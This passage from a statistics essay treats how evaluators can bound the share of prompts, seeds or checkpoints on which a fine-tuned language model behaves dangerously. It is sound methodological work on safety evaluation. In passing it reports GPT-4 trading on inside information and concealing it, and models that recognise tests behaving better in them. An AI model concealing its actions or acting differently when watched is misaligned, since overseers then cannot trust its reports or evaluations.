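The formula gives a result that is too small unless all the probabilities are equal or γ0 is 0 or 1. If we write a unit's probability as e^t, the logarithm of (1 − γ0) × e^t + γ0 is a convex function of t. The average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average t, which here corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities.

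The error can change a conclusion. Suppose five of ten prompts have a probability of 0.0001 and the other five have a probability of 0.5. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.74, while the correct calculation gives 0.66.

Using the largest unit p-value fixes this, because each prompt's p-value is calculated from its own reshuffled answers. The chance that an unaffected prompt has a p-value of t or less is therefore at most t, whatever its null distribution. This means the probability that all N prompts have p-values of t or less is at most what the earlier formula gives with t in place of p(m). This bound holds even if prompts with noisier results are more likely to be affected, a possibility that the figure of 0.46 does not account for.

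Whether the repair weakens the result depends on which prompt has the smaller effect. If the prompt with few answers has the smaller effect, the largest p-value is 0.81 and the result is 0.905², or 0.82, which is much weaker than necessary. If the prompt with many answers has the smaller effect, its p-value is 0.01, and the other prompt's p-value could be well below 0.81. If the other prompt's p-value were 0.05, the result would be 0.28.

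An evaluator who tests many behaviours with combined permutations can apply the same repair by converting every effect, from both the true and the reshuffled data, to a p-value before comparing units. Coarse p-values would make the test less sensitive, and according to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, the loss can be considerable when p-values replace effects in a correction for many tests.

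### Published safety prompts

The evaluator must also have drawn the units from the population the claim covers, because reshuffling cannot correct a sample drawn from a different one. Well-known safety prompts are likely to cause problems, since they may have entered the training data of later models.

Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, examined the insider-trading prompt, which other researchers released in November 2023. GPT-4 had often acted on the inside information and then concealed it. The full article, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes 200 new versions with the same meaning, split equally among four lengths: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each model answered each prompt 100 times.

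| Model | Violations on the published prompt | Violations on other wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | About 31% | Similar at similar lengths, near zero when much shorter, very low when much longer |
| Llama 3.3 | Above 85% | Near zero when much shorter, otherwise high and variable |
| Llama 2 | In line with its length | Rising with length |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Near each model's peak | Lower when much shorter or much longer |

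An evaluator who tested Llama 3.3 only on the published prompt would greatly overestimate how often it breaks the law when the request is short. Libert and Henselmans suggest that exposure to the prompt in training made Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 more likely to fail on it. This is surprising, since one might expect developers to train their models to refuse a well-known test. The published prompt would then make a model look safer than it is.

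Aithos only inferred from the dates of the models' training data that they had seen the published prompt, and had no copies of the same models trained without it. Claude Haiku 3 also had its highest violation rates on the published prompt and wordings of similar length, though its training data should predate the prompt. Qwen 3 did about as badly on new wordings of similar length as on the published one, so length may explain much of the difference. The prompt is also well known because GPT-4 misbehaved on it, so it may be unusually good at provoking misbehaviour in other models.

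If published prompts behave differently from fresh ones, for whatever reason, a sample of published prompts cannot support a claim about prevalence among fresh ones. Suppose 90% of published prompts are affected but only 20% of fresh ones. An evaluator who samples ten published prompts would have a 35% chance of finding all ten affected, and would then claim a prevalence above 74%.

The 200 new wordings all describe one scenario, so they form a single cluster for estimating what fraction of dangerous requests in general a model would carry out. They can show how it responds to rewordings of that scenario, but not that overall fraction.

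### Reshuffling within blocks

When answers within a unit depend on one another in a known way, the evaluator can allow only reshuffles that preserve the dependence. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) develops this approach for data with several levels, such as families that contain both twins and other siblings. The researcher draws a tree of the relationships and swaps only branches with the same structure. The method doesn't require estimating how strong the dependence is.

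One simulation used data for 36 people in nine families, each with a pair of identical twins and two other siblings, to test for a relationship between two measurements that were in fact unrelated. When both measurements were strongly similar within families, unrestricted reshuffling produced false alarms 10.4% of the time instead of 5%. Restricted reshuffling brought the rate back to 5.0%. When only one of the measurements was similar within families, unrestricted reshuffling did not raise the false alarm rate.

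The same happened with real data. Winkler and colleagues compared height, weight and body mass index with the thickness and area of the brain's cortex in about 500 people, many of them siblings. With unrestricted reshuffling, four small regions showed a significant relationship. None remained significant when the reshuffling preserved the family structure.

Restricting which observations can be swapped makes a permutation test less sensitive, and the loss is greatest in small samples. For 15 observations in five blocks of three, allowing swaps only within blocks reduced the number of possible permutations from 1.3 trillion to 7,776 and the chance of detecting a real effect from about 48% to 35%. When the restrictions followed the family structure of 518 people, that chance fell only from 49.6% to 48.4%.

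For a language model, the right restriction depends on how the evaluator collected the answers. If each day's batch contains both tested and control answers, the evaluator should swap labels only within a day. If each conversation belongs entirely to one condition, the evaluator should swap whole conversations. This would prevent the false result from the two long conversations described earlier, but with only two conversations the p-value cannot fall below 0.5. With three conversations per condition, the minimum is 0.05, and with four it is 0.014, however many answers each conversation contains. Starting a fresh conversation for every answer avoids this limit.

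When a training run is tested on several prompts with several judges, the answers are grouped by both prompt and judge. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) shows that reshuffling separately within each cell of a two-way table gives a valid test, even if samples are small and cells contain different numbers of observations. An evaluator could therefore make a cell for every combination of prompt and judge, and swap labels only between answers in the same cell.

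Exact exchangeability is lost if the evaluator uses the condition labels to define the blocks, according to *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025). For example, the evaluator might check which answers came from the fine-tuned model before sorting them into blocks. The paper's experiments form blocks from the pooled values of all observations, which is allowed because pooling ignores the labels.

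Sometimes it is unclear whether blocks are needed. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) requires reshuffling within known sites, families and matched pairs. One of its clinical datasets had no such documented structure, so the main analysis reshuffled participants freely, and a separate restricted analysis tested whether hospitalisation made a difference. An evaluator who suspects that, for example, the time of day affects a model's answers can likewise run both the free and the restricted test.

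Block permutation can correct the p-value of a single training run, but it can't make ten runs from the same checkpoint independent, because it only reshuffles answers and the developer still has only one checkpoint.

### Fewer units or a narrower claim

One way to restore independence is to use only one unit from each cluster. A developer with two fine-tuning runs from each of five checkpoints would pick one run per checkpoint at random, before looking at the results. The five chosen runs are independent if the checkpoints are, but the highest lower bound the developer could get drops from 0.74 with ten runs to 0.55 with five.

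Alternatively, the developer can treat the cluster itself as the unit. For a checkpoint, the developer would summarise all its fine-tuning runs in one measure, as Sellam and colleagues do when they average over fine-tuning seeds. This uses all the data, but the claim is then about the fraction of checkpoints, and the developer has to decide how bad a checkpoint's runs must be before it counts as affected. Dowding and Haufe point out that researchers lose sensitivity when they reduce each person to a single number and ignore how precise each number is. Unit p-values avoid part of this loss, because the same effect gives a smaller p-value when it is estimated from more data.

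Using separate controls for each seed either costs more money or makes the comparisons less sensitive. For ten seeds with 20 tested answers each, the evaluator needs 200 control answers, split into ten sets of 20. Sharing all 200 among the seeds would make the results dependent. Separate sets avoid this, but the standard error of each comparison is then about a third larger than with sharing, assuming that scores vary equally under both conditions. A fixed baseline also avoids the dependence, if the evaluator can justify one.

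Narrowing the claim requires no new data and can change whether a result is significant. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT by adding sentences with the pronouns switched. One method trained new models on the altered data from the start, and the other added it only at the end of pretraining. The models trained on it from the start were less biased by 0.064. This difference was not significant when the analysis allowed for chance in both the pretraining seeds and the choice of the 60 test occupations (p = 0.132), but it was significant when the analysis treated the occupations as fixed (p = 0.005). The claim therefore has good support for these 60 occupations but not for occupations in general.

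A claim about a single checkpoint is sometimes all a developer needs. A company that intends to build all its products on one checkpoint may want to know how often fine-tuning that checkpoint goes wrong, and has less reason to care about checkpoints it never trained. If the company replaces the checkpoint, it has to test again.

### Whether enough units remain

For claims about whole training pipelines, these corrections leave too few units to learn much. A developer with one checkpoint has one unit, so the lower bound cannot exceed 0.05. Ten pretraining runs, as in PolyPythias, would raise that maximum to 0.74, and the 25 copies of BERT would raise it to 0.89, but these are small models.

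Treating ten runs from one checkpoint as ten independent units would only hide the shortage of checkpoints, because the runs contain no information about how other checkpoints behave. If ten checkpoints exist, fine-tuning each of them once is better than fine-tuning one of them ten times.

Repeating only the end of pretraining would be a compromise that takes less compute. Lu and colleagues created six checkpoints from one by repeating a final stage at most 1% as long as the training before it. They chose a different kind of text for each branch, so the branches are not random draws from one population. But a developer could use the same mixture of text in every branch and change only its random order. The resulting claim would cover reruns of the final stage and the fine-tuning, but not of the earlier pretraining that all the branches share.

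For fine-tuning from a single checkpoint, the number of units depends mostly on budget. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of GPT-4o, plots three seeds for each fine-tuned model. Two more seeds would be enough to support a claim about the majority of reruns if all five were clearly affected.

The objection is weakest for prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 test sentences came from between 40 and 64 handwritten examples. If the evaluator used only one sentence per example, the ceiling would fall from 0.99 for 240 independent sentences to 0.93 for 40. Using one sentence per example doesn't correct for the researchers having also picked sentences by hand. Forty examples would be enough for almost any practical claim about widespread behaviour. A greater difficulty is that even if 90% of such examples were affected, all forty would be affected only 1.5% of the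 time.

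## Methods for a behaviour present in a minority of units

Suppose fine-tuning has made a model dangerous on a fifth of prompts. An evaluator tests 40 prompts, and eight are affected so strongly that each has a p-value of at most 0.001. The other 32 are unaffected, and because the judge scores harm on a fine scale, their p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

With 40 prompts, the minimum statistic rejects the global null only if the largest p-value is at most 0.05^(1/40), or 0.928. The p-values of all 32 unaffected prompts fall below that threshold only 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, the evaluator can't claim that the behaviour exists, even though eight prompts clearly show it.

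Testing more prompts doesn't help. With 400 prompts, 80 of them affected, the cut-off rises to 0.993, but 320 unaffected prompts have to stay below it, and the chance that they all do is still 9%. That chance equals 0.05 raised to the power of the unaffected share, here 0.05^0.8, whatever the sample size, so a method for behaviours present in a minority of prompts has to work even when most prompts show no effect.

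### Counting the significant prompts

The simplest such method ignores how weak the weak results are. The evaluator fixes a cut-off α for the unit-level test, usually 0.05, and counts the prompts whose p-values reach it. A randomly drawn prompt tests positive with probability

θ = (1 − γ) × α + γ × s,

where s is the sensitivity of the test. If the prompts are independent, the number of positives among n prompts follows a binomial distribution with probability θ. The evaluator doesn't know s and sets it to 1, as in the minimum statistic. Replacing θ with the observed share of positives, k/n, and solving for γ gives the estimate

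(k/n − α) / (1 − α).

If the eight affected prompts are the only positives, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.95, or 0.16. The lower bound comes from the θ at which eight or more of 40 prompts would test positive 5% of the time. This θ is 0.104, which corresponds to a γ of 0.06, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that more than about 6% of prompts are affected. The evaluator can also reject the global null that no prompts are affected, because 40 unaffected prompts would produce eight or more positives only 0.07% of the time.

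The estimate of 0.16 is below the true 20% because the formula subtracts the expected number of false alarms, and none occurred here. On average, 1.6 of the 32 unaffected prompts would also test positive. With ten positives, the estimate is 0.21 and the lower bound 0.10.

A stricter cut-off makes better use of strong effects. If the evaluator had decided beforehand to count only p-values of 0.001 or less, the same eight prompts would give an estimate of 0.20 and a lower bound of 0.10. But prompts with a moderate behaviour rate would no longer count. As a compromise, the evaluator can test every positive prompt again with fresh answers and count it only if it is significant both times, which is practical with language models but rarely with people. Two tests at 0.05 have a joint false-alarm rate of 0.0025, and only the eight to ten positive prompts need the extra answers.

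Counting also copes with yes/no grades, because a prompt that never produces a harmful answer is just one more negative.

Donhauser, Florin and Baillet (2018), in *Imaging of neural oscillations with embedded inferential and group prevalence statistics*, applied this method to magnetic recordings of brain activity from 17 people watching a moving pattern. Fast gamma rhythms became stronger in all 17, which gives a lower bound of 0.83 on the prevalence of the effect. The slower beta rhythm became stronger in only eight, which gives a lower bound of 0.22, too low to conclude that most people show the effect. They then analysed the eight as a subgroup, but warned that the results might not hold for the majority. An evaluator who finds eight dangerous prompts in 40 is in a similar position and would also want to know what those prompts have in common.

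Setting s to 1 is safe for a lower bound, but it can make the estimate much too low. If the sensitivity is known, the denominator of the estimate is s − α. For a test that catches only half of the affected prompts, eight positives in 40 give an estimated prevalence of 0.15/0.45, or 33%, instead of the 16% obtained with s = 1.

### A higher-ranked effect instead of the smallest

Hirose's i-test (2021), another method from brain imaging, is closer to the minimum statistic. It uses the i-th smallest effect, with i chosen in advance, so the result doesn't depend on how small the i − 1 weakest units' effects are.

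It is easier to follow if one counts from the strongest effect downwards. Let t be the p-value of the r-th strongest of N effects, so that r units have p-values of t or less. If the prevalence is γ0, each unit reaches t with a probability of at most

θ = (1 − γ0) × t + γ0.

The p-value for the prevalence null is the binomial probability that at least r of the N units do so:

Σ C(N, j) × θ^j × (1 − θ)^(N − j), summed over j from r to N.

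If r equals N, only the last term remains, θ^N, which is the formula for the minimum statistic.

The next table applies this to the 40 prompts. Beyond the eighth rank, the p-values belong to unaffected prompts and vary between experiments, so the table uses the median for each rank.

| Effect used | Its p-value | Lower bound on γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th strongest | at most 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 8th strongest | at most 0.001 | 0.10 |
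| 10th strongest | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 12th strongest | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 20th strongest | 0.36 | about 0 |
| 40th strongest (the smallest) | 0.98 | none |

The bound is highest when the chosen rank is close to the number of affected prompts, which the evaluator doesn't know. A moderate error in the rank lowers the bound only slightly. Using the tenth-ranked effect, which comes from an unaffected prompt, gives about the same bound as using the eighth. Choosing the middle of the ranking fails to reject the global null about half the time.

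Trying every rank and reporting the best bound would push the rate of false claims above the 5% limit. Even with two unaffected units, where the only ranks are the smaller and the larger effect, picking the better result afterwards raises the chance of falsely rejecting the global null from 5% to 8.9%.

The i-test and the count use the same binomial distribution. In the count, the evaluator fixes the p-value and finds how many prompts reach it. In the i-test, the evaluator fixes the number of prompts and finds the p-value that this many reach. The count suits an evaluator who knows what evidence would be convincing for a single prompt, and the i-test suits one who has a rough idea of how many prompts are affected.

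### Bayesian prevalence

Ince et al. developed a Bayesian method that uses the same count to calculate how probable different prevalences are, which a confidence bound doesn't give. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution.

Their model is the binomial one with s set to 1, so θ = (1 − γ) × α + γ. The prior on the prevalence γ is uniform from 0 to 1. After k positives in n units, the posterior for θ is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, cut off below α because θ cannot be smaller than the false-alarm rate. Converting θ back to γ gives the posterior for the prevalence, which peaks at (k/n − α)/(1 − α), the same estimate as before.

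For eight positives in 40, the peak is at 0.16, and the narrowest interval that contains 96% of the probability runs from 0.05 to 0.31. Ince et al. use 96% to show that the level is arbitrary and to discourage readers from treating the interval as a significance test at 0.05. There is a 95% probability that the prevalence is above 0.07, which is close to the confidence bound of 0.06.

In one of their simulations, each of 50 participants has a true effect drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the population average is zero. Each participant completes 500 trials, and a two-sided test finds a significant effect in 32 participants. A test of the population average correctly finds no significant effect. The estimated prevalence is 0.62, with a 96% interval from 0.47 to 0.76. Fine-tuning could produce the same pattern by making a model more harmful on some prompts and less harmful on others.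 A developer measuring danger should therefore use one-sided tests, so that only increases in harm count.

In the simulation, the estimate of 0.62 is the fraction of participants in whom this experiment would detect an effect. The fraction truly affected is 100%, because the true effects come from a continuous bell curve and practically every participant's effect therefore differs from zero. If each participant had completed 20 trials instead of 500, only about 13% would be expected to test positive, and the estimate for the same population would be around 0.09.

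Ince et al. deliberately estimate the fraction of units that would test positive, because this requires only a known false-alarm rate. Estimating the fraction truly affected would require the test's sensitivity, which is unknown. The lower end of the interval also holds for the fraction affected, but the upper end does not. For the 40 prompts, 0.31 is an upper limit on the share that would test positive with this number of answers, and the share of affected prompts could be much larger. Anyone who reports such an estimate for a language model should therefore state how many answers each prompt received.

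The uniform prior has little influence on an estimate from 40 prompts and more on one from a handful of seeds. If five of six seeds test positive at 0.05, the Bayesian 95% lower limit is 0.45, compared with 0.39 from the confidence bound. The prior gives a 90% probability that more than a tenth of units are affected, which few developers would believe about a rare dangerous behaviour. The published code accepts other beta distributions as priors.

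Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, list results that all put the lower end of the 96% interval at about 0.25: 4 positives out of 5, 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20, and 22 out of 50. So 80% of units must test positive in a sample of 5 to give about the same lower bound as 44% in a sample of 50. They mention that the method can also be applied to deep neural networks.

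### Larger effects and differences between models

Results may be significant both for a prompt where one answer in four is harmful and for a prompt where every answer is, but the second prompt is more worrying. Ince et al. therefore estimate the prevalence of effects above a series of thresholds. For each threshold, they count the units that exceed it and replace α with the probability that an unaffected unit would do so. They simulated three experiments with similar prevalences of significant results, and found no evidence in one that anyone in the population had a test statistic above 12, while in another the estimated prevalence of effects that large was about 50%.

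For language models, the thresholds could be 5, 10 and 15 harmful answers out of 20. The evaluator would report, for example, that an estimated 16% of prompts give at least 5 harmful answers and 4% give at least 15. Using several thresholds requires the same number of answers and the same control rate for every prompt, because otherwise the false-alarm rate at a given threshold would differ between prompts. The basic count does not require this, as long as each unit-level test keeps to the same α.

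The same approach can compare two groups. Ince et al. simulated a group of 60 people, of whom 45 tested positive, and a group of 40, of whom 11 tested positive. The estimated difference in prevalence was 0.49, with a 96% interval from 0.29 to 0.67, and the true difference was 0.50. An evaluator could use this calculation to compare prompts from two sources.

Comparing two models on the same prompts requires a different calculation, because a prompt that elicits dangerous behaviour from one model often elicits it from the other. The calculation depends on the number of prompts on which the two models differ. In a simulation of two tests on the same 50 people, 8 people were positive on both tests, 19 only on the first and 5 only on the second. The estimated difference between the tests' positive rates was 0.28, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.46, and the true difference was 0.25.

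### At least five of these six seeds

All the methods so far treat the tested units as a random sample. If a developer cares only about the models already trained, or picked the units by hand, a partial conjunction test is more suitable. Benjamini and Heller set out the general test in 2008. In *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021), the null hypothesis is that at most u − 1 of n individual null hypotheses are false, where the analyst chooses u. Rejecting it means concluding that at least u are false. In genetics, for example, a researcher might test for a link between a gene variant and a trait in n separate studies, to find out whether the link is real in at least u of them.

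The simplest version uses a Bonferroni correction. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, takes the u-th, and multiplies it by n − u + 1.

Consider again the six seeds, of which five have p-values of at most 0.01 and one has a p-value of 0.6. The minimum statistic gave a lower bound of only 0.02. To test whether at least five seeds are affected, the developer multiplies the fifth-smallest p-value, which is at most 0.01, by 2. This gives a combined p-value of at most 0.02, so the developer can claim that at least five are affected. If that claim were false, at least two of the six seeds would be unaffected, and five of the six p-values could be 0.01 or less only if at least one of those two seeds reached 0.01 by chance. The probability of that is at most 0.01 + 0.01, even if the seeds are dependent.

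This makes the method useful when seeds share a set of control answers, because each seed's p-value remains valid and the Bonferroni argument requires only that. Five positives out of six at a cut-off of 0.05 give a lower bound of 0.39 on the fraction of all seeds in the population that show the behaviour, but this bound requires independent seeds. A developer about to release one of the six models would find the claim about those six more useful, while one who plans to retrain would need the claim about the population.

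The method doesn't show which five seeds are affected. Identifying them would usually require testing each seed with a cut-off of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, to correct for running six tests. If the five p-values were all exactly 0.01, none would meet that cut-off, so the developer could claim that at least five of the six models are affected without being able to identify any of them.

The developer must also either choose u in advance or test "at least one", then "at least two" and so on, stopping at the first failure. Testing in sequence keeps the chance of a false claim at 5%, but with five p-values of 0.01 it fails at the first step, where the result is 6 × 0.01, or 0.06. With the 40 prompts, however, the eight small p-values pass every step up to "at least eight of these 40", where the result is 33 × 0.001, or 0.033.

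Partial conjunction tests suit Schreiber and Goldstein's results because they chose their open models by hand. Eleven of the models had two seeds, and the larger of a model's two p-values tests whether it was affected on both. This larger p-value was below 0.001 for two models. Multiplying the second-smallest value by 10 gives at most 0.01, which supports the claim that at least two of the 11 models were affected on both seeds. The third-smallest value was 0.026, and multiplying it by 9 gives 0.23, so the data don't support the claim that at least three were.

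### Strong effects on a few prompts and weak effects on all of them

The following table shows every method's results on both datasets. The pre-chosen rank results apply if the evaluator picked the eighth-strongest prompt and the fifth-strongest seed.

| Method | 40 prompts, 8 affected | Six seeds, one with p = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest effect | usually no bound | more than 0.02 |
| Count at 0.05 | more than 0.06 | more than 0.39 |
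| Pre-chosen rank | more than 0.10 | more than 0.41 |
| Bayesian, 95% limit | more than 0.07 | more than 0.45 |
| Partial conjunction | at least 8 of the 40 tested | at least 5 of the 6 tested |

The methods would rank differently for an effect that is weak but universal. Suppose all 20 prompts are affected, but the unit-level test detects each one only half the time. A typical count is then ten positives, which gives a lower bound of 0.27. If the p-values come from a normally distributed measure, the largest of the 20 has a median of 0.57, which gives a lower bound of 0.68. The minimum statistic gives the higher bound because it uses weak results, such as a p-value of 0.06, that counting treats as no evidence.

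The minimum statistic is therefore better when an evaluator expects nearly every unit to show at least a slight effect, and counting is better when many units may show none. An evaluator who can't tell in advance can calculate both bounds at 97.5% confidence and report the higher one, which limits the overall chance of a false claim to 5%. The stricter confidence level lowers the bounds modestly, from 0.68 to 0.61 for the weak universal effect and from 0.06 to 0.04 for eight positives in 40. Allefeld and colleagues did not consider the minimum statistic the definitive solution, and presented it partly to show that established tools were enough for claims about prevalence.

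How an evaluator divides a fixed budget between participants and trials also affects power. Ince et al. found that the power of a test of the average depends mainly on the number of participants and hardly improves beyond about 100 trials each. The estimated prevalence depends mainly on the number of trials per participant, and adding participants beyond about 50 improves it little.

The choice between more prompts and more answers per prompt matters a lot when the behaviour occurs in 10% of answers to an affected prompt. With 1,600 answers in total, an evaluator could test 40 prompts with 20 answers per condition. The test's sensitivity would be only 4%, so if a fifth of the prompts are affected, the expected number of detections is 0.3. Testing 12 prompts with 66 answers per condition takes about the same number of answers and raises the sensitivity to 80% and the expected number of detections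 to about two. But 12 prompts are too few for a precise estimate, so weak effects require more answers in total.

Neuroscientists also complain of low power. In *Comparing neural representations derived from different cross-validation models*, a discussion on a brain-imaging forum, one commenter recommends prevalence tests for claims about a population but warns that current ones have little power and need at least half of the participants to show the effect. That requirement applies only to tests of whether the majority show the effect. Smaller fractions can still be detected, since eight positives in 40 are enough to put the lower bound on prevalence above zero. The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. A participant may fail to show an effect because there is none or because the data are too noisy, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases. Ince and colleagues acknowledge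 a related weakness, that separate tests cannot pool information across participants. A hierarchical model can, because it estimates all the individual effects together with their distribution in the population. Such a model can be more sensitive, but it has to assume a shape for that distribution, and the usual bell curve would fit badly if 20% of prompts were strongly affected and 80% were unaffected.

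To check for noise, the forum reply suggests testing each participant separately for an effect that must be present. A 2026 poster, *Challenges in group-level statistical inference*, uses a similar idea to compare a permutation test of the global null with an estimate of prevalence. It applies both to recordings of the brain's electrical activity at rest, looking for the change in the alpha rhythm between open and closed eyes, one of the most reliably replicated effects in the field. If a method finds a low prevalence for an effect that nearly everyone is known to have, it is probably failing to detect the effect in some people.

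Evaluators of language models can create affected units on purpose to measure the test's sensitivity. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the model to misbehave at a known rate on 20 chosen prompts, then run the same unit-level test on them. If the test detects 15 of the 20, its sensitivity is about 75%, and the estimate for eight positives in 40 rises from 0.16 to 0.15/0.70, or 0.21. The correction holds only if the planted behaviour is about as frequent, and as easy for the judge to recognise, as the behaviour the developer is looking for.

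## Setting an upper limit when few or no units show the behaviour

Decisions to release a model often rest on the claim that at most a small fraction of prompts or deployments is affected. The evidence is usually a test in which few or no units showed the behaviour. It is safe to assume that the test catches every affected unit when calculating a lower bound, but not when setting an upper limit, because affected units that the test misses look the same as unaffected ones.

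### No positives among 300 prompts

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random, and none of them produces a harmful answer. If a fraction θ of all prompts would test positive, the chance of no positives among N prompts is (1 − θ)^N. This chance falls to 5% when θ equals

1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the positive fraction. For 300 prompts it is 0.99%. Statisticians often use 3/N instead, a good approximation known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 discussion with stressing that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

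*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to published safety benchmarks. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%. For a benchmark of 2,100 prompts, the limit would be 0.14%. Kaur also calculates the chance that an unsafe model would give no harmful answers. For a model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully, the chance is 59% on 520 prompts and 12% on 2,100. For a model that answers one in 10,000 harmfully, it is 95% and 81%.

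Veterinary authorities make the same kind of claim when they declare a region free from a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Authorities therefore choose a "design prevalence", such as 10%, and test enough animals to have a 95% chance of finding a case if at least that share is infected. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, which covers a sheep and goat disease, notes that up to 10% of the animals could still be infected if they find none.

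### Dividing by sensitivity

The limit of 0.99% applies to the prompts that would test positive. An affected prompt tests positive only with probability s, the sensitivity of the test, so the positive fraction is γ × s if there are no false alarms. The upper limit on prevalence is therefore

(1 − 0.05^(1/N)) / s.

Suppose an affected prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. If the evaluator draws ten answers per prompt, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from an affected prompt (the sensitivity) is 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40. The upper limit on prevalence is then 0.99%/0.40, or 2.5%. With one answer per prompt, the sensitivity is 0.05 and the limit is 20%, even though all 300 prompts were clean in both cases.

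The evaluator can make the 5% figure part of the claim instead of an assumption about the model. If a prompt counts as affected only when its behaviour rate is at least 5%, ten answers have at least a 0.40 chance of revealing the behaviour on each affected prompt. The evaluator can then claim that the model shows the behaviour at least 5% of the time on at most 2.5% of prompts. If the baseline were zero, so that any prompt with a nonzero rate counted as affected, the evaluator could not make such a claim, because affected prompts could have rates so low that hardly any test would catch them.

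A few positives raise the limit but can still leave it useful. One positive among the 300 prompts would put the limit on prevalence at 3.9%, and two would put it at 5.2%. Kaur discusses a published example, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The developers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the fraction of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. If one such response in five was enough to flag a prompt, the test had only a 23% chance of flagging a prompt that produced them at a 5% rate, so up to about 14% of prompts could have had rates that high. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the average rate.

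When the test also gives false alarms, a formula from epidemiology corrects for both kinds of error. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the true prevalence is

(observed fraction + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where specificity is the share of unaffected units that test negative. The earlier estimate of 33% from eight positives in 40 used the same correction. If sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, the denominator is zero, because affected and unaffected units are then equally likely to test positive. For an upper limit, an evaluator who doesn't know the false-alarm rate can safely set it to zero, which gives the highest limit. Overstating the sensitivity is the dangerous mistake.

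Sensitivity is usually an estimate, so it is uncertain too. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most standard intervals for a corrected prevalence treat sensitivity and specificity as known. In the earlier example, the test caught 15 of the 20 prompts with planted behaviour, an estimated sensitivity of 0.75. Dividing 0.99% by 0.75 gives a limit of 1.3%. To allow for the small number of planted prompts, the developer can calculate a lower limit for the sensitivity and an upper limit for the positive fraction, each at 97.5% confidence. These are 0.51 and 1.2%, and dividing the second by the first raises the limit on prevalence to 2.4%.

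Kaur recommends a similar check for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The testers should run their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability and report how often the procedure succeeds. Developers often have such models, but almost none report the result. Even this check can overstate sensitivity, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than the reference model did.

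In red teaming, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the model's previous answer, has completed one trial in Kaur's terms. Putting N = 100 into the formula would give an upper limit of 3%, but a single failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%.

### Three thousand answers to divide

The next table compares three ways of allocating 3,000 answers when every answer is harmless. The last three columns show the upper limit on prevalence if affected prompts produce harmful answers 50%, 5% or 1% of the time.

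| Prompts × answers each | Limit on positive fraction | Rate of 50% | Rate of 5% | Rate of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 300 × 10 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 30 × 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 15% |

If 3,000 answers can be collected, taking one from each of 3,000 prompts gives the lowest limit, however often affected prompts produce harmful answers. Another answer to an old prompt is less useful than an answer to a new one, because an earlier answer may already have shown that the old prompt is affected. This seldom happens when the rate of harmful answers is low, so ten answers to each of 300 prompts are then almost as good. At a rate of 0.1%, no way of dividing the answers among prompts gives a useful limit, because all 3,000 would be harmless 5% of the time even if every prompt were affected.

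*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) recommends using part of a budget for repeats, which may seem to conflict with these results. In its example, an evaluator wants the average success rate over 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, but has a budget of only 1,100 runs. The paper proposes running every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the repeated tasks nearly always give the same result twice, the evaluator can infer that the remaining runs would change the average little. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this design gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing 1,100 runs at random in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

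Cheng and colleagues' tasks are a fixed list, so once every task has been run, the remaining uncertainty comes only from runs the evaluator hasn't seen. When prompts are instead sampled from a large population, most of the uncertainty comes from untested prompts, and running the same prompts again doesn't reduce it.

A fixed list of prompts also permits a stronger claim about every prompt on it. If an evaluator draws 59 answers to each of 300 listed prompts (17,700 in total) and all are harmless, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that none of the 300 prompts produces harmful answers 5% of the time or more. If even one did, the chance that all 59 of its answers were harmless would be below 5%. A sample of prompts from an unlimited population, however large, cannot support the same claim about the whole population.

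### When repeated answers are worth the cost

An evaluator who wants to know which prompts are affected has to sample each prompt more than once, because a single harmless answer is weak evidence about that prompt. Repeats also help with errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, it will flag about 15 of 3,000. The evaluator then has to read those answers, or draw new ones to the same prompts, to find out whether the behaviour was in fact absent.

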